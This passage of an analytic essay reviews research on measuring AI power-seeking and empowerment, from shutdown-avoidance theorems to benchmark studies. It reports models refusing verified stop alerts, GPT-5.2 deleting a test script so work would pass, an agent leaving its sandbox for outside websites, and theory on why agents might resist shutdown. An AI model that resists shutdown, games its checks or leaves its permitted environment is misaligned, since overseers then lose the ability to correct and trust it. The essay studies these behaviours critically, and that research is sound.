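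Gallow then assumes that the values an agent assigns to outcomes are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to be above or below that average by any given amount. The agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two one-off acts. With n acts, the agent chooses any particular one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 12.5% for four acts. The 14% for shutdown falls toward this same 12.5% as the number of messages that could be picked at random grows.

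Even so, Gallow finds three biases in what such agents choose:

- They favour acts that leave less to chance, if their values for outcomes follow a normal distribution.
- In many decisions, they favour keeping their current desires. If an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly take the first prize, it keeps them two times in three.
- They favour choices that lead to more choices later. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of four later prizes, it takes today's only one time in five.

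The preference for later choices differs from a preference for survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so an agent that commits to a random plan will probably play. Removing humans might also leave an agent with fewer choices, because other agents often force decisions on it. Gallow concludes that these biases give some reason for concern but don't make catastrophe the default outcome.

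### Retargetable agents

The 2021 theorem covers only optimal agents, but real agents make mistakes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

In their simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, two of the six possible settings make death best and four make a fruit best. Swapping death's utility with either fruit's turns each setting that leads to death into one that leads to survival. In general, if each setting that leads to the smaller group of outcomes has n swaps that make it lead to the larger group, and no two swaps produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings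 lead to the larger group as to the smaller one. The settings don't have to represent goals. For example, if a program reads a number from 1 to 6 and lets Pac-Man die only on a 1, five of its six settings lead to survival.

The result still depends on what the settings describe. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible moves. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a version where every move except down is fatal. If the settings assign rewards to moves, most settings lead the player to choose a fatal move. If they assign rewards to later situations, most settings lead the player down the ladder to safety. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

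The size of the effect also depends on what the settings reward. If they assign a separate reward to every screen the player could see after 1,000 steps, a huge majority of settings favour leaving the first room, because many more screens are possible outside it. If they assign rewards only to types of item, and the agent can explore three more rooms, the argument relies on a single swap between the values of a key and a sword, and shows only that at least as many settings favour leaving as staying. An agent that never learns to leave the first room isn't retargetable in this sense, so Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to grow as training methods improve.

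The retargetability argument avoids the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but it doesn't resolve the objection about counting, because designers choose settings for a reason rather than picking each with equal probability.

### Goals that come from training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for the training process by considering *training-compatible* goals, those for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

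Suppose a trained agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. The rewards of states it never visited in training had no effect on its behaviour in training, so shuffling those rewards among the states gives another goal compatible with that behaviour. If the agent can reach n states that it could keep returning to, and it cares enough about the future, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, the guaranteed minimum is three quarters. Merging the three into one lowers it to a half.

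Krakovna and Kramar make several simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal chosen at random from the goals compatible with its training. It can't return to any state it visited in training. Rewards are never negative, which matters because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. If rewards could be negative, the agent might shut down to avoid collecting more of them.

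The assumption about random selection seems the weakest to me. In CoinRun, the agent learned to head for the end of the level, a simple feature of the states it had seen, and it applied this to unfamiliar states rather than giving them arbitrary values. To predict what a trained agent will do, we need to know which features it will learn to pursue, and we can't find that out by counting unvisited states.

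Other arguments start from how training might shape those features. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such a goal might behave well in training to avoid penalties, and the rewards it earns would then strengthen the goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* says that developers who try to train agents not to seek power may well find it fairly easy, but still predicts that agents with problematic objectives will seek power by default.

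Thorstad is more optimistic because language models learn a lot about morality from text. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do after long training to achieve results.

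### Which claims survive a new description

The most robust claims are about what one position allows that another doesn't. If one reachable set contains another, it still does after outcomes are merged, because merging affects both sets in the same way. An agent with absolute power also keeps it after merging.

Splitting outcomes can cause problems even for these claims. Tarsney's argument for survival works if the outcomes concern only coffee or paperclips, since an idle agent and a switched-off one produce the same amount of each. But if the description also includes whether the operators got the shutdown they asked for, surviving no longer keeps every outcome available, because an agent can't bring about that shutdown by staying on and doing nothing. Tarsney also notes that absolute power may be impossible if the description is detailed enough.

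The fractions "three quarters of goals" and "n/(n + 1) of goals" both change when someone splits or merges states and then treats the new states as interchangeable. They stay the same only if the probabilities of different goals change to match, which requires assumptions from outside the list of states about which goals are likely.

A claim about an agent whose goal is known doesn't require counting outcomes. An agent that wants only to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on until it has done so, however many ways there are to describe it being off. The case for worrying about shutdown is therefore strongest when there is evidence about what a particular agent wants. A designer who expected Dreamland to keep an agent harmless just because it contains so many states would be making the mistake that the example illustrates, which is to infer what an agent will do from such a count.

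## Experiments in which the description of outcomes changed the score

Theorems about power start from a given list of states. A web browser or a video game has too many states to list, so researchers who measure power there need another way to decide which outcomes count as different. They may leave the decision to a neural network, pick a few variables, or draw up categories by hand. In experiments of all three kinds, the decision affected the results.

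### Estimating empowerment from text

A language-model agent reads text, such as the contents of a web page, and acts by writing text, such as an instruction to click a link. The same situation can appear in many different words, which makes it hard to count how often an action leads to an outcome. Song and colleagues therefore use neural networks to estimate effective empowerment, the version based on the policy an agent actually follows. They define it as

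I(aₜ; s* | sₜ)

averaged over the states the agent visits. This is how much the agent's current action aₜ tells about a later state s*, for someone who already knows the current state sₜ. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.

Their method, EELMA, works from records of what the agent saw and did:

1. A pretrained text encoder turns each observation and action into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. A small network then shrinks each list to 32 numbers.
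2. Another network sees a current observation and a batch of later ones, only one of which really followed it. The network learns to give the true continuation the highest score.
3. The network repeats the exercise with the agent's action as an extra clue.
4. The estimate is the score with the action minus the score without it, averaged over the records.

These scores are called *contrastive* because the network learns by contrasting the true continuation with false ones. After training, the score without the action approximates log [p(s* | s) / p(s*)], and the score with the action approximates log [p(s* | s, a) / p(s*)]. Subtracting the first from the second cancels p(s*), which is how common the later state is overall, and leaves log [p(s* | s, a) / p(s* | s)]. The average of this is the mutual information.

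Suppose someone presses On and Off equally often on a reliable lamp. After they press On, the probability that the lamp is lit is 1 given the press and ½ without that information, so the difference between the log probabilities is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Off gives the same result, so the average is 1 bit, the correct value. In practice, each score also contains an error, and the subtraction removes the errors only if they are equal.

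The embedding determines which outcomes count as the same. If the encoder gave "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is off" identical numbers, the estimate would be zero however well the switch worked. The encoder learns this description of the world partly from its original training text and partly from further training on the agent's records, without anyone writing it by hand. The further training rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps identify the true continuation.

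### Rewording the same position

Song and colleagues first tested the method on two games simple enough to calculate the answer by counting. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 board with boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct counts, where 1 means both rank the states in the same order. As expected, an agent shut in by fixed boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could move the boxes scored higher still.

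They then had a small language model reword every observation. "Agent location: (2, 3)" might become a sentence about an agent sitting comfortably at (2, 3). The rewording didn't change the games, but it changed the average scores, given here in bits:

| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Direct count, original text | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, original text | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Direct count, reworded text | 0.011 | 0.082 |
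| EELMA, reworded text | 0.155 | 0.025 |

In principle, random rewording shouldn't change the score. It gives each state many descriptions, but because they are assigned at random, the agent's action is as informative about what follows as it was before. The direct count fails because data are limited. If every description of a starting position is unique, the records contain only one action for each description, so there are no different actions whose later events can be compared.

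EELMA handled the rewording well in Gridworld but badly in the Tower of Hanoi, where its estimate fell to less than a tenth of the true value. The rewording may be partly responsible. One version called the four disks in a stack "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first", which would puzzle a person too. Song and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the method copes only partially, but in the main text they call it robust and report a root-mean-square error of only 0.127 bits for the reworded Tower of Hanoi. That seems inconsistent with an average estimate that is 0.27 bits too low, because a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the error in the average unless the two calculations weight the states differently.

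The choice of encoder also affects the estimate. On the reworded Gridworld, the typical error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits across three encoders and was lowest for the smallest encoder. Using an encoder without further training roughly doubled the error compared with adapting it lightly to the game. When Song and colleagues retrained more of the encoder, the training collapsed.

### Web browsing and customer service

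The more realistic tests used the benchmarks WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites, and τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. Song and colleagues compared each agent's empowerment with its average discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success the longer the agent took to reach it.

GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B attempted the WebArena tasks. On three of the four sites (copies of GitLab and Reddit, and the administration pages of a shop), the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. In τ-bench's airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 had empowerment scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, and their rewards were in the same order.

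The WebArena result depends on whether speed counts as part of performance. On the Reddit copy, o3 completed 17% of the tasks, more than GPT-4o (14%) or GPT-4o-mini (5%), yet it had the lowest empowerment of the three. It was slower than GPT-4o, so discounting for time put GPT-4o ahead. On the shop's administration pages, o3 again completed more tasks than GPT-4o but had lower empowerment. An evaluator who cared how many tasks an agent could finish, but not how quickly, would find the measure less impressive.

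Song and colleagues also asked whether something simpler would work as well, such as how widely an agent roams. They pooled the sites in each benchmark and calculated the rank correlation of each measure with reward:

| Measure | WebArena | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
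| Length of the record | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of visited states that are new | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Empowerment does best in both columns. There is good reason to expect this, because an agent that acts erratically visits many states, but its actions don't reliably determine which ones. The evidence is weak, though, because the WebArena figure comes from only 16 combinations of model and site. Even if those were independent, a correlation of 0.39 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance about one time in seven.

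The τ-bench figure comes from only six points, three from airline tasks and three from retail tasks. The retail points were in reverse order, and pooling them with the airline points can hide this. If three points are in perfect order and three are in reverse order, the pooled correlation is still 0.77 as long as the first three are higher on both measures.

### When varied failures look like influence

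In the retail tasks, the smaller models scored higher on empowerment than the larger one. They often called tools that didn't exist or filled in calls incorrectly, and each mistake produced its own error message. The message could be predicted from the mistake, so the mutual information was high. All three models passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks.

The four-button panel can reproduce the problem. Suppose somebody cuts the wires to the lamp and the door and adds a screen that displays a different error message for each button. A person who presses at random has 2 bits of effective empowerment if the four messages count as four outcomes, and 0 bits if they all count as "it didn't work". In Gridworld, invalid moves scored low, but every invalid move left the observation unchanged, so the game's designers had in effect already merged the errors.

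An evaluator could merge the retail errors too, but one worried about hacking would want to keep them separate. Someone probing a system for weaknesses learns a lot from small differences between its error messages.

Qwen2.5-32B's result on the Reddit copy has a similar explanation. In 43 of 106 attempts, the model left the copy for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. It did poorly at its tasks but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3, because it reached a wide variety of pages. This influence was real, in that the model's actions determined which page appeared next, but the task designers had no interest in those pages. A safety evaluator might be very interested in them, since they would want to know if a model left its intended environment.

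On the fourth WebArena site, the customer side of the shop, empowerment and reward were unrelated. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could already navigate the shop well enough but failed to reason correctly about what they found, for example when a task asked for the price range of a particular printer brand. We can't tell from the pages an agent can reach whether it has understood them. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

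These failures also bear on the theory behind the method, which Song and colleagues adapt from a theorem by Vivek Myers and others. In the theorem, empowerment sets a lower limit on an agent's average reward across goals. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread evenly over the states. Dividing one part of the world into more states therefore gives it a larger share of the reward, and an agent that controls only error messages or irrelevant websites will look capable, even though the rewards in real tasks are in other states.

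The method still depends partly on task lists. EELMA takes no goal or reward as input, but the agents need instructions before they do anything, and Song and colleagues had a language model write extra WebArena tasks to get enough behaviour to analyse. The mix of tasks can affect the score, since an agent that always pursues the same goal can succeed every time and still score zero.

Newer models have long since overtaken all the ones tested, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models. No one seems to have published a replication on current models. One would be useful because the retail failure occurred where every model was near the bottom of the scale, and current models would probably be far above that. They might have the opposite problem, because a model that reliably picks the best action for each task varies its behaviour only as much as the tasks do, so its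 score could measure the variety of the tasks.

### Logging in as a gain in power

Song and colleagues also tried using empowerment to detect when an agent gains access to something. They changed the shop's administration site so that agents started logged out and had to find the username and password on another page and enter them before starting their task.

GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step, but failed in all 20 attempts without that memory. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The estimator was not given any information that logging in mattered. Valid entries scored higher because a correct password gives the agent many pages to choose between.

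The true quantity can't be below zero, so the negative score shows that the estimate is imprecise. Individual password entries averaged 0.21 bits when valid and −0.15 bits when invalid. The average error for invalid entries was therefore at least 0.15 bits, about 70% of the average score for valid ones. Comparing the two groups is still informative, but a monitor that raised an alarm at a fixed score would need careful testing.

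Logging in was also part of the assigned task, and the published instructions give the address of the page with the passwords. The estimator would give much the same result for an agent that used a stolen password, so it can flag a gain in access but doesn't show whether anyone authorised it. Song and colleagues therefore propose it as a preliminary screen, and say that high empowerment doesn't by itself mean that an agent is seeking power.

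### One learned feature in SafeLife

An experiment from 2020 shows how a description can affect an agent's behaviour as well as its score. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue auxiliary goals. In the early tests, these goals gave every state its own random reward, which was possible because the gridworlds had only dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states.

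SafeLife takes place on a large grid where cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent can disrupt some fragile patterns just by walking past. It earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but gets no reward or penalty for what happens to the green cells that are also on the board. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

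Turner and colleagues needed an auxiliary goal that an agent could learn. They let the agent wander at random, collected 100,000 screens, and trained a network called an *autoencoder* to compress each screen into a single number from which it could reconstruct the screen as well as possible. That number became the auxiliary reward. They compared this with a *random projection*, which shrinks the screen, multiplies each part by a random weight and adds up the results. Both methods reduce each of billions of states to one number and treat screens with the same number as equally good, but they differ in which screens share a number.

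The side effects, as a share of those caused by an agent with the same learning method and no penalty, were as follows:

| Task | Learned feature | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | Slight reduction |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About 100% |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Slightly worse than the learned feature |
| Building patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 52% |

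The agent with the learned feature earned at least as much reward as the unpenalised agent in every task except the one with more green cells. The feature helped even though it was a single number learned without any information about which side effects were bad. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes an agent worse at a wide range of goals, so measuring its ability to achieve almost any goal would reveal the damage. The random projection did poorly on the second task, which suggests that this is true of fewer goals than they think.

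Turner and colleagues compressed each screen into a description of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers and used a random weighting of those numbers as the auxiliary goal. In most settings, using more numbers led to more side effects, apparently because the resulting goals were harder to learn. The exception was when every episode took place on a new board, where 16 numbers worked well. Using four or eight auxiliary goals was also worse than using one, although one of the earlier gridworlds had needed about five. They couldn't explain this. A more detailed description preserves more of what might matter, but the agent also has to estimate how well it could do on every goal defined in terms of that description, and a bad estimate makes the penalty meaningless.

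The figures are less stable than the table suggests. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the standard version of the method had just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent, compared with 28% in the main experiment. The randomly generated boards affected the results considerably.

A cruder penalty, on any cell that differed from its starting state, gave better side-effect scores in the second and third tasks, though the agent generally earned less reward. Green cells stay still in those tasks unless the agent disturbs them, so the penalty tracked the score closely. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The score itself also reflects a choice of outcomes, since it counts only green cells and would be perfect for an agent that wrecked everything else.

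### Counting the skills an agent can carry out

Calculating the largest possible empowerment in a complex world is harder than calculating what an agent's habits give it. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, approach this through *skills*, which are policies that the agent can carry out from a given starting point and that lead to recognisably different results. Their method trains two policies together:

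1. The first policy moves the agent around for a while and stops at some state.
2. The method picks a random code, and the second policy carries out the skill that the code stands for.
3. A classifier looks at the starting state and a later state and guesses the code.
4. The second policy earns a reward when the guess is good, so it learns skills with results that are easy to tell apart. Its average reward, suitably normalised, estimates a lower limit on the starting state's empowerment.
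5. The first policy earns that estimate as its own reward, so it learns to go where many skills are available.

If an agent has k equally likely skills and the classifier never confuses their results, the starting state has at least log₂ k bits of empowerment. Unlike the original definition, this version lets the agent react to what it sees during a skill. At the four-button panel, the first policy would learn to wait, because the agent has four distinguishable skills before it presses a button and none afterwards.

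The largest test was in Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft with 22 defined achievements. Without receiving any reward for them, the agent reached seven or eight achievements per game after a billion steps. Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier methods for exploring without rewards reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a table and used it to craft tools, and avoided or killed zombies. Early in training, it learned to shut itself in at night behind a wall of plants and tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complicated crafting.

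This is impressive, but the agent didn't discover by itself that materials and tools mattered. The game's observations contain 1,345 numbers, and Ji and colleagues let the classifier see only the 12 that describe the agent's inventory. They did this because an agent that counted health and hunger as outcomes would try to control them precisely and might, for instance, learn a skill for making itself ill. The restriction is sensible, but it also points the agent towards what the test rewards, because many of Crafter's achievements involve collecting or making things.

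The number of achievements and the empowerment estimate also diverged. One variation reached more than nine achievements, but its values no longer estimated a lower limit on empowerment. In another, the estimates collapsed while the number of achievements stayed high. A rise in achievements is therefore not good evidence that the agent has become better at increasing its empowerment.

The choice of variables had its clearest effect in an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, in an arena with a ball. When the classifier received all 42 features, including the ant's position and the angles of its joints, the first policy walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, because the ant had the most room to move there. When the classifier received only the ball's position, the first policy walked to the ball, and the skills kicked it in different directions. The ant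 also started closer to the ball in the second version, so the choice of variables may not explain all of the difference. Still, the definition predicts such a difference, because approaching the ball raises the score only in the second version.

Even after the variables are chosen, the score depends on how different two results must be to count as two skills. Suppose an agent can slide a marker anywhere along a track one metre long. If only positions at least ten centimetres apart count as different, it has about 10 options, or 3.3 bits. At one centimetre, it has about 100 options, or 6.6 bits. In their robot experiments, Ji and colleagues add random noise to the classifier's input so that a tiny joint movement isn't enough to identify a skill. They add none in Crafter, where items come in whole numbers.

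They also restricted the classifier so that a skill had to move the agent in a consistent direction through the classifier's representation of the world. When they allowed a more flexible classifier, the ant's estimated empowerment rose but its behaviour got worse. With the ball as the outcome, the ball passed through 280 squares of the arena during training, compared with 539 under the restricted classifier. The flexible classifier could tell apart skills that barely differed, so the agent had no incentive to do anything more ambitious.

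Ji and colleagues therefore judged their agents partly by measures chosen for each environment, such as the distance to the ball or the number of achievements. They needed some idea of what behaviour was interesting to decide which version of a task-free measure worked.

### What a current test of power-seeking counts

Evaluators of power-seeking usually skip these measures and draw up a list of worrying actions. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them routine jobs, such as setting up a user account or a web service. They count an action as power-seeking if it acquires resources, evades oversight or resists termination beyond what the job requires. A language model reads the records and looks for five kinds of behaviour:

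| Category | Example from the definition | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying the environment | Changing settings to turn off security monitoring | 2.38% |
| Acquiring resources | Taking computing power, or money to buy more | 0.87% |
| Self-preservation | Tampering with an off-switch, or starting copies on outside servers | 0.34% |
| Increasing autonomy | Exploiting a flaw to gain an administrator's rights | 0.27% |
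| Concealment | Deleting the record of its commands | 0.25% |

The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. Azarm and colleagues conclude that current models show little spontaneous power-seeking in this kind of work. Oddly, the average score for modifying the environment alone is higher than the overall rate. This may be because they used both specialised judges, each looking for one category, and a combined judge that considered everything at once.

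The conclusion depends a good deal on how the study separates its categories. In some runs, the models received a security alert, with the correct verification code, telling them to stop work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of its runs. The study's definition of power-seeking includes resisting oversight, and refusing to stop sounds like an example of that, but Azarm and colleagues score it separately as "resistance to goal modification". Opus 4.6's rate on the main measure is only 1%.

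The separation has some merit. The alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, and Opus 4.6 argued that an attacker could have stolen the code. A human administrator who received a suspicious instruction to drop everything might also refuse. But the headline figure then depends on a judgement about why the models refused, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know that refusals were common.

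Cheating on the tests that checked the models' work also has its own category. When GPT-5.2 couldn't configure a server, it deleted the test script, which could easily count as an unauthorised change to the environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking, partly because it read the list of upcoming jobs as permission to start them. Azarm and colleagues regard this as confusion but didn't score such mistakes separately, and they say that doing so would have lowered the model's rate. They also told the judges not to flag unnecessary use of administrator rights where it was standard practice.

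To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers instructed a model to gain extra privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. This shows that the judge catches blatant cases, but it is little evidence that it catches subtle ones. The correction assumes that the judge missed nothing in the other 2,749 tasks, although people checked only a sample of them.

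Even a perfect judge would struggle to see some kinds of power in this setting. Routine Linux jobs give a model few chances to earn money or copy itself elsewhere, though both appear among the examples. *RepliBench*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests those abilities directly, with 86 tasks that check whether a model can obtain its own weights (the numbers that make it up), run on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access over time. It measures whether models can do these things when asked, not whether they would choose to. Neither the list of examples nor *RepliBench* has a category for influence over people, such as winning someone's trust or becoming so useful that nobody wants to switch the model off.

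Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company screened its training environments for incentives instead of actions. Anthropic checked whether the environments rewarded goals beyond the immediate task, and whether gaining power, resources or influence would help a model earn a high reward. It found no environment that scored highly on these criteria. This approach can cover forms of power that the writer of a list never thought of, as long as whoever applies the criteria recognises them. But it concerns what training might encourage, and Anthropic acknowledges that models may also pick up such tendencies in other ways.

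An empowerment estimate might complement a list like SysAdmin's by detecting a sudden gain in access that nobody had thought to list. It would also count power that an agent holds legitimately, which SysAdmin excludes by design. A model given full control of a company's servers and budget would be very powerful even if it took nothing beyond what its job gave it, and its power-seeking score could then be zero.

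## Whether a measure can be free of any prior description of the world

In all these experiments, somebody or some neural network had to decide which outcomes counted as different. A better measure might seem to avoid the decision by working from nothing but the agent and the world. The argument that this is impossible runs as follows:

1. Any situation has many true descriptions. Some differ only in what they call the outcomes, and others in how finely they divide them.
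2. A measure that needs no prior description can't favour one of these over another.
3. It must therefore rank agents in the same order after someone relabels, splits or merges the outcomes.
4. No measure can do this unless it ranks all agents equally.

A measure free of any prior description of the world would therefore be useless. Sugden makes a version of this argument about freedom of choice when he argues against neutral measures of opportunity.

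The fourth premise has a short proof. Suppose a description merges all outcomes into one, "something happened". Every agent can bring about that outcome and no other, so all agents have the same reachable set. Any measure calculated from the reachable set therefore gives them the same score. If the ranking of agents has to be the same in every description, all agents must tie in every description.

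A defender can fairly object that "something happened" is a terrible description. This objection treats some descriptions as better than others, so it gives up the second premise, but that premise may be worth giving up. It then matters whether less extreme changes of description also change how agents rank, and whether there is a best description that doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

### What relabelling and splitting change

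Renaming outcomes does not change their number, their entropy, or a distribution of goals that treats them all alike, but splitting outcomes changes all three. Suppose the description of the four-button panel also records whether it is raining outside, and rain is as likely as not. The four possible outcomes become eight, and if the agent presses at random, the entropy of the outcome rises from 2 bits to 3. A distribution of goals that treats all eight alike also differs from one that treats the original four alike, because it gives most agents strong preferences about whether it rains.

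Mutual information does better. The rain carries no information about which button the agent pressed, so the figure stays at 2 bits.

The problem with symmetric goals is part of a wider problem with assigning probabilities without evidence. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, begin with the rule of maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the evidence allows. If the language can only describe an object as colourful or not colourful, the rule gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. If the language instead has separate words for red, blue and green, and an object can be any combination of them, seven of the eight combinations are colourful, so the probability is 7/8.

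Evidence doesn't remove the problem. Suppose someone learns that half of all birds fly. With the terms "bird" and "flies", the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that a thing is a bird. With the terms "bird" and "flying bird", there are three possibilities (a flying bird, a flightless bird, or not a bird), so the probability is 2/3.

A better rule can't fix this. Suppose a rule doesn't depend on the choice of language and gives "colourful" a probability of α. Suppose also that an object is exactly one of red, blue, green or colourless. "Red or not red" is also a two-way division we know nothing about, so red must have probability α too, and so must blue and green. But colourful means red, blue or green, so 3α = α, which holds only if α is 0.

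Halpern and Koller prove more generally that if the evidence only rules some possibilities out, a rule that doesn't depend on the representation can't narrow the probability of an open question to a range smaller than 0 to 1. Such a rule also can't assume by default that two unrelated facts are independent. The usual calculation of goal-averaged power relies on a similar assumption, because it gives every outcome its own independent reward. If we replace "colourful" with "shutdown is the best outcome", the same reasoning explains why splitting the shutdown state raised the share of goals that favour shutdown.

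### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information survived the rain, but it doesn't survive every split. Let A be the action, Y the outcome in a detailed description, and Z the outcome after someone merges some of the values of Y. The information that Y and Z together carry about A can be added up in either order:

I(A; Y, Z) = I(A; Y) + I(A; Z | Y)

I(A; Y, Z) = I(A; Z) + I(A; Y | Z)

Anyone who knows Y can work out Z, so Z adds nothing once Y is known, and I(A; Z | Y) is zero. Therefore

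I(A; Y) = I(A; Z) + I(A; Y | Z)

The last term can't be negative, because learning something never increases uncertainty on average. So I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; Y), which means that processing an outcome can't add information about the action that produced it. This is the *data-processing inequality*.

The result also holds for empowerment. The mixture of actions that gives the highest figure in the merged description gives at least as high a figure in the detailed one, where another mixture may give a still higher figure.

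The term I(A; Y | Z) is the information lost by merging. On the four-button panel, ignoring the door loses 1 bit, because someone who sees that the lamp is on still can't tell which of two buttons the agent pressed. Ignoring the rain loses no information.

Merging therefore never raises an agent's empowerment, and splitting never lowers it. But a split can raise one agent's empowerment without changing another's, which can reverse their order. For example, a dimmer might have eight buttons, one for off and seven for different brightness levels, and no control over the door. If the description records only whether the lamp is on and whether the door is open, the dimmer's empowerment is 1 bit and the four-button panel's is 2. If it also records brightness, the dimmer's rises to 3 bits and the panel's stays at 2.

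### The finest description

The detailed description may seem to give the true figure, and the others underestimates. If so, nobody would have to choose a description, because the right one would include every difference there is.

A dead panel is a good test of this idea. Its four buttons aren't connected to anything, but each keeps the fingerprint of whoever presses it. As with the panel whose screen showed error messages, the agent has 0 bits of empowerment by lamp and door but 2 bits once fingerprints count, the same as at a working panel. A dead panel with eight buttons does better still. The empowerment at each panel, in bits, is:

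| Differences that count | Working panel, four buttons | Dimmer, eight buttons | Dead panel, four buttons | Dead panel, eight buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on or off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp on or off, door | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness, door | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness, door, fingerprints | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The last row gives the logarithm of the number of buttons, whatever the buttons do. Adding more detail can't change these scores. They can't fall, by the data-processing inequality, and they can't rise, because an outcome can't carry more information about the action than the action itself contains. Song and colleagues' customer-service agents were a real case of the dead panel, because each of their failed tool calls produced a different error message.

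Physics makes the problem general. A *microstate* is the exact state of every particle in a system. In classical mechanics the laws are reversible, which means that two different microstates never develop into the same one. If they did, nobody could run the process backwards from there. Now suppose an agent starts from a known microstate and has k actions, each of which leaves the world, including the agent's own body, in a different microstate. The argument has three steps:

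1. The k microstates stay different for ever, because the laws are reversible.
2. The exact state of the world at any later time therefore reveals which action the agent took, so H(A | Y) = 0.
3. The mutual information is then H(A), which is at most log₂ k.

If the world is described in full physical detail, an agent with k physically distinct movements has an empowerment of log₂ k at every horizon, from a second to a million years. Empowerment normally counts actions with the same outcome only once, but at this level of detail no two actions have the same outcome. Pressing a button with the thumb, for example, leaves different traces from pressing it with a finger. A prisoner drumming on a table therefore has as much empowerment as a general signing orders, if both have the same number of physically distinct movements.

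The argument requires knowing the exact starting state. Suppose one button flips a hidden switch and another leaves it alone. Someone who doesn't know how the switch was initially set can't tell from its final position which button the agent pressed. An evaluator could therefore restore the differences between panels by assuming some ignorance about the starting state, so that faint traces of a button press can't be distinguished from the effects of other causes. But the working panel differs from the dead one only when the description of the world leaves something out, so the score would depend on what the evaluator treats as unknown, and that choice is itself a prior description of the world.

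### Describing the agent completely as well

The calculation so far fixed everything exactly except the agent's action. A complete description would also include the agent's brain or processor. If the laws are deterministic, only one action is then possible, so H(A) is zero, as is every measure based on mutual information. The finest description therefore gives log₂ k if it leaves out the causes of the action and 0 if it includes them.

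Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, argues that we create agents by leaving out the causes of their actions. A gas warms up when it is compressed, whether a person compresses it or wind pushes it down a mountainside. The person or the wind is an "agent" as long as we aren't interested in why it moved as it did. People seem like agents in a stronger sense because their inner workings are too complex for anyone to reconstruct, but Rovelli thinks this also comes from ignoring physical links, and that agency makes "no sense at the microscopic level".

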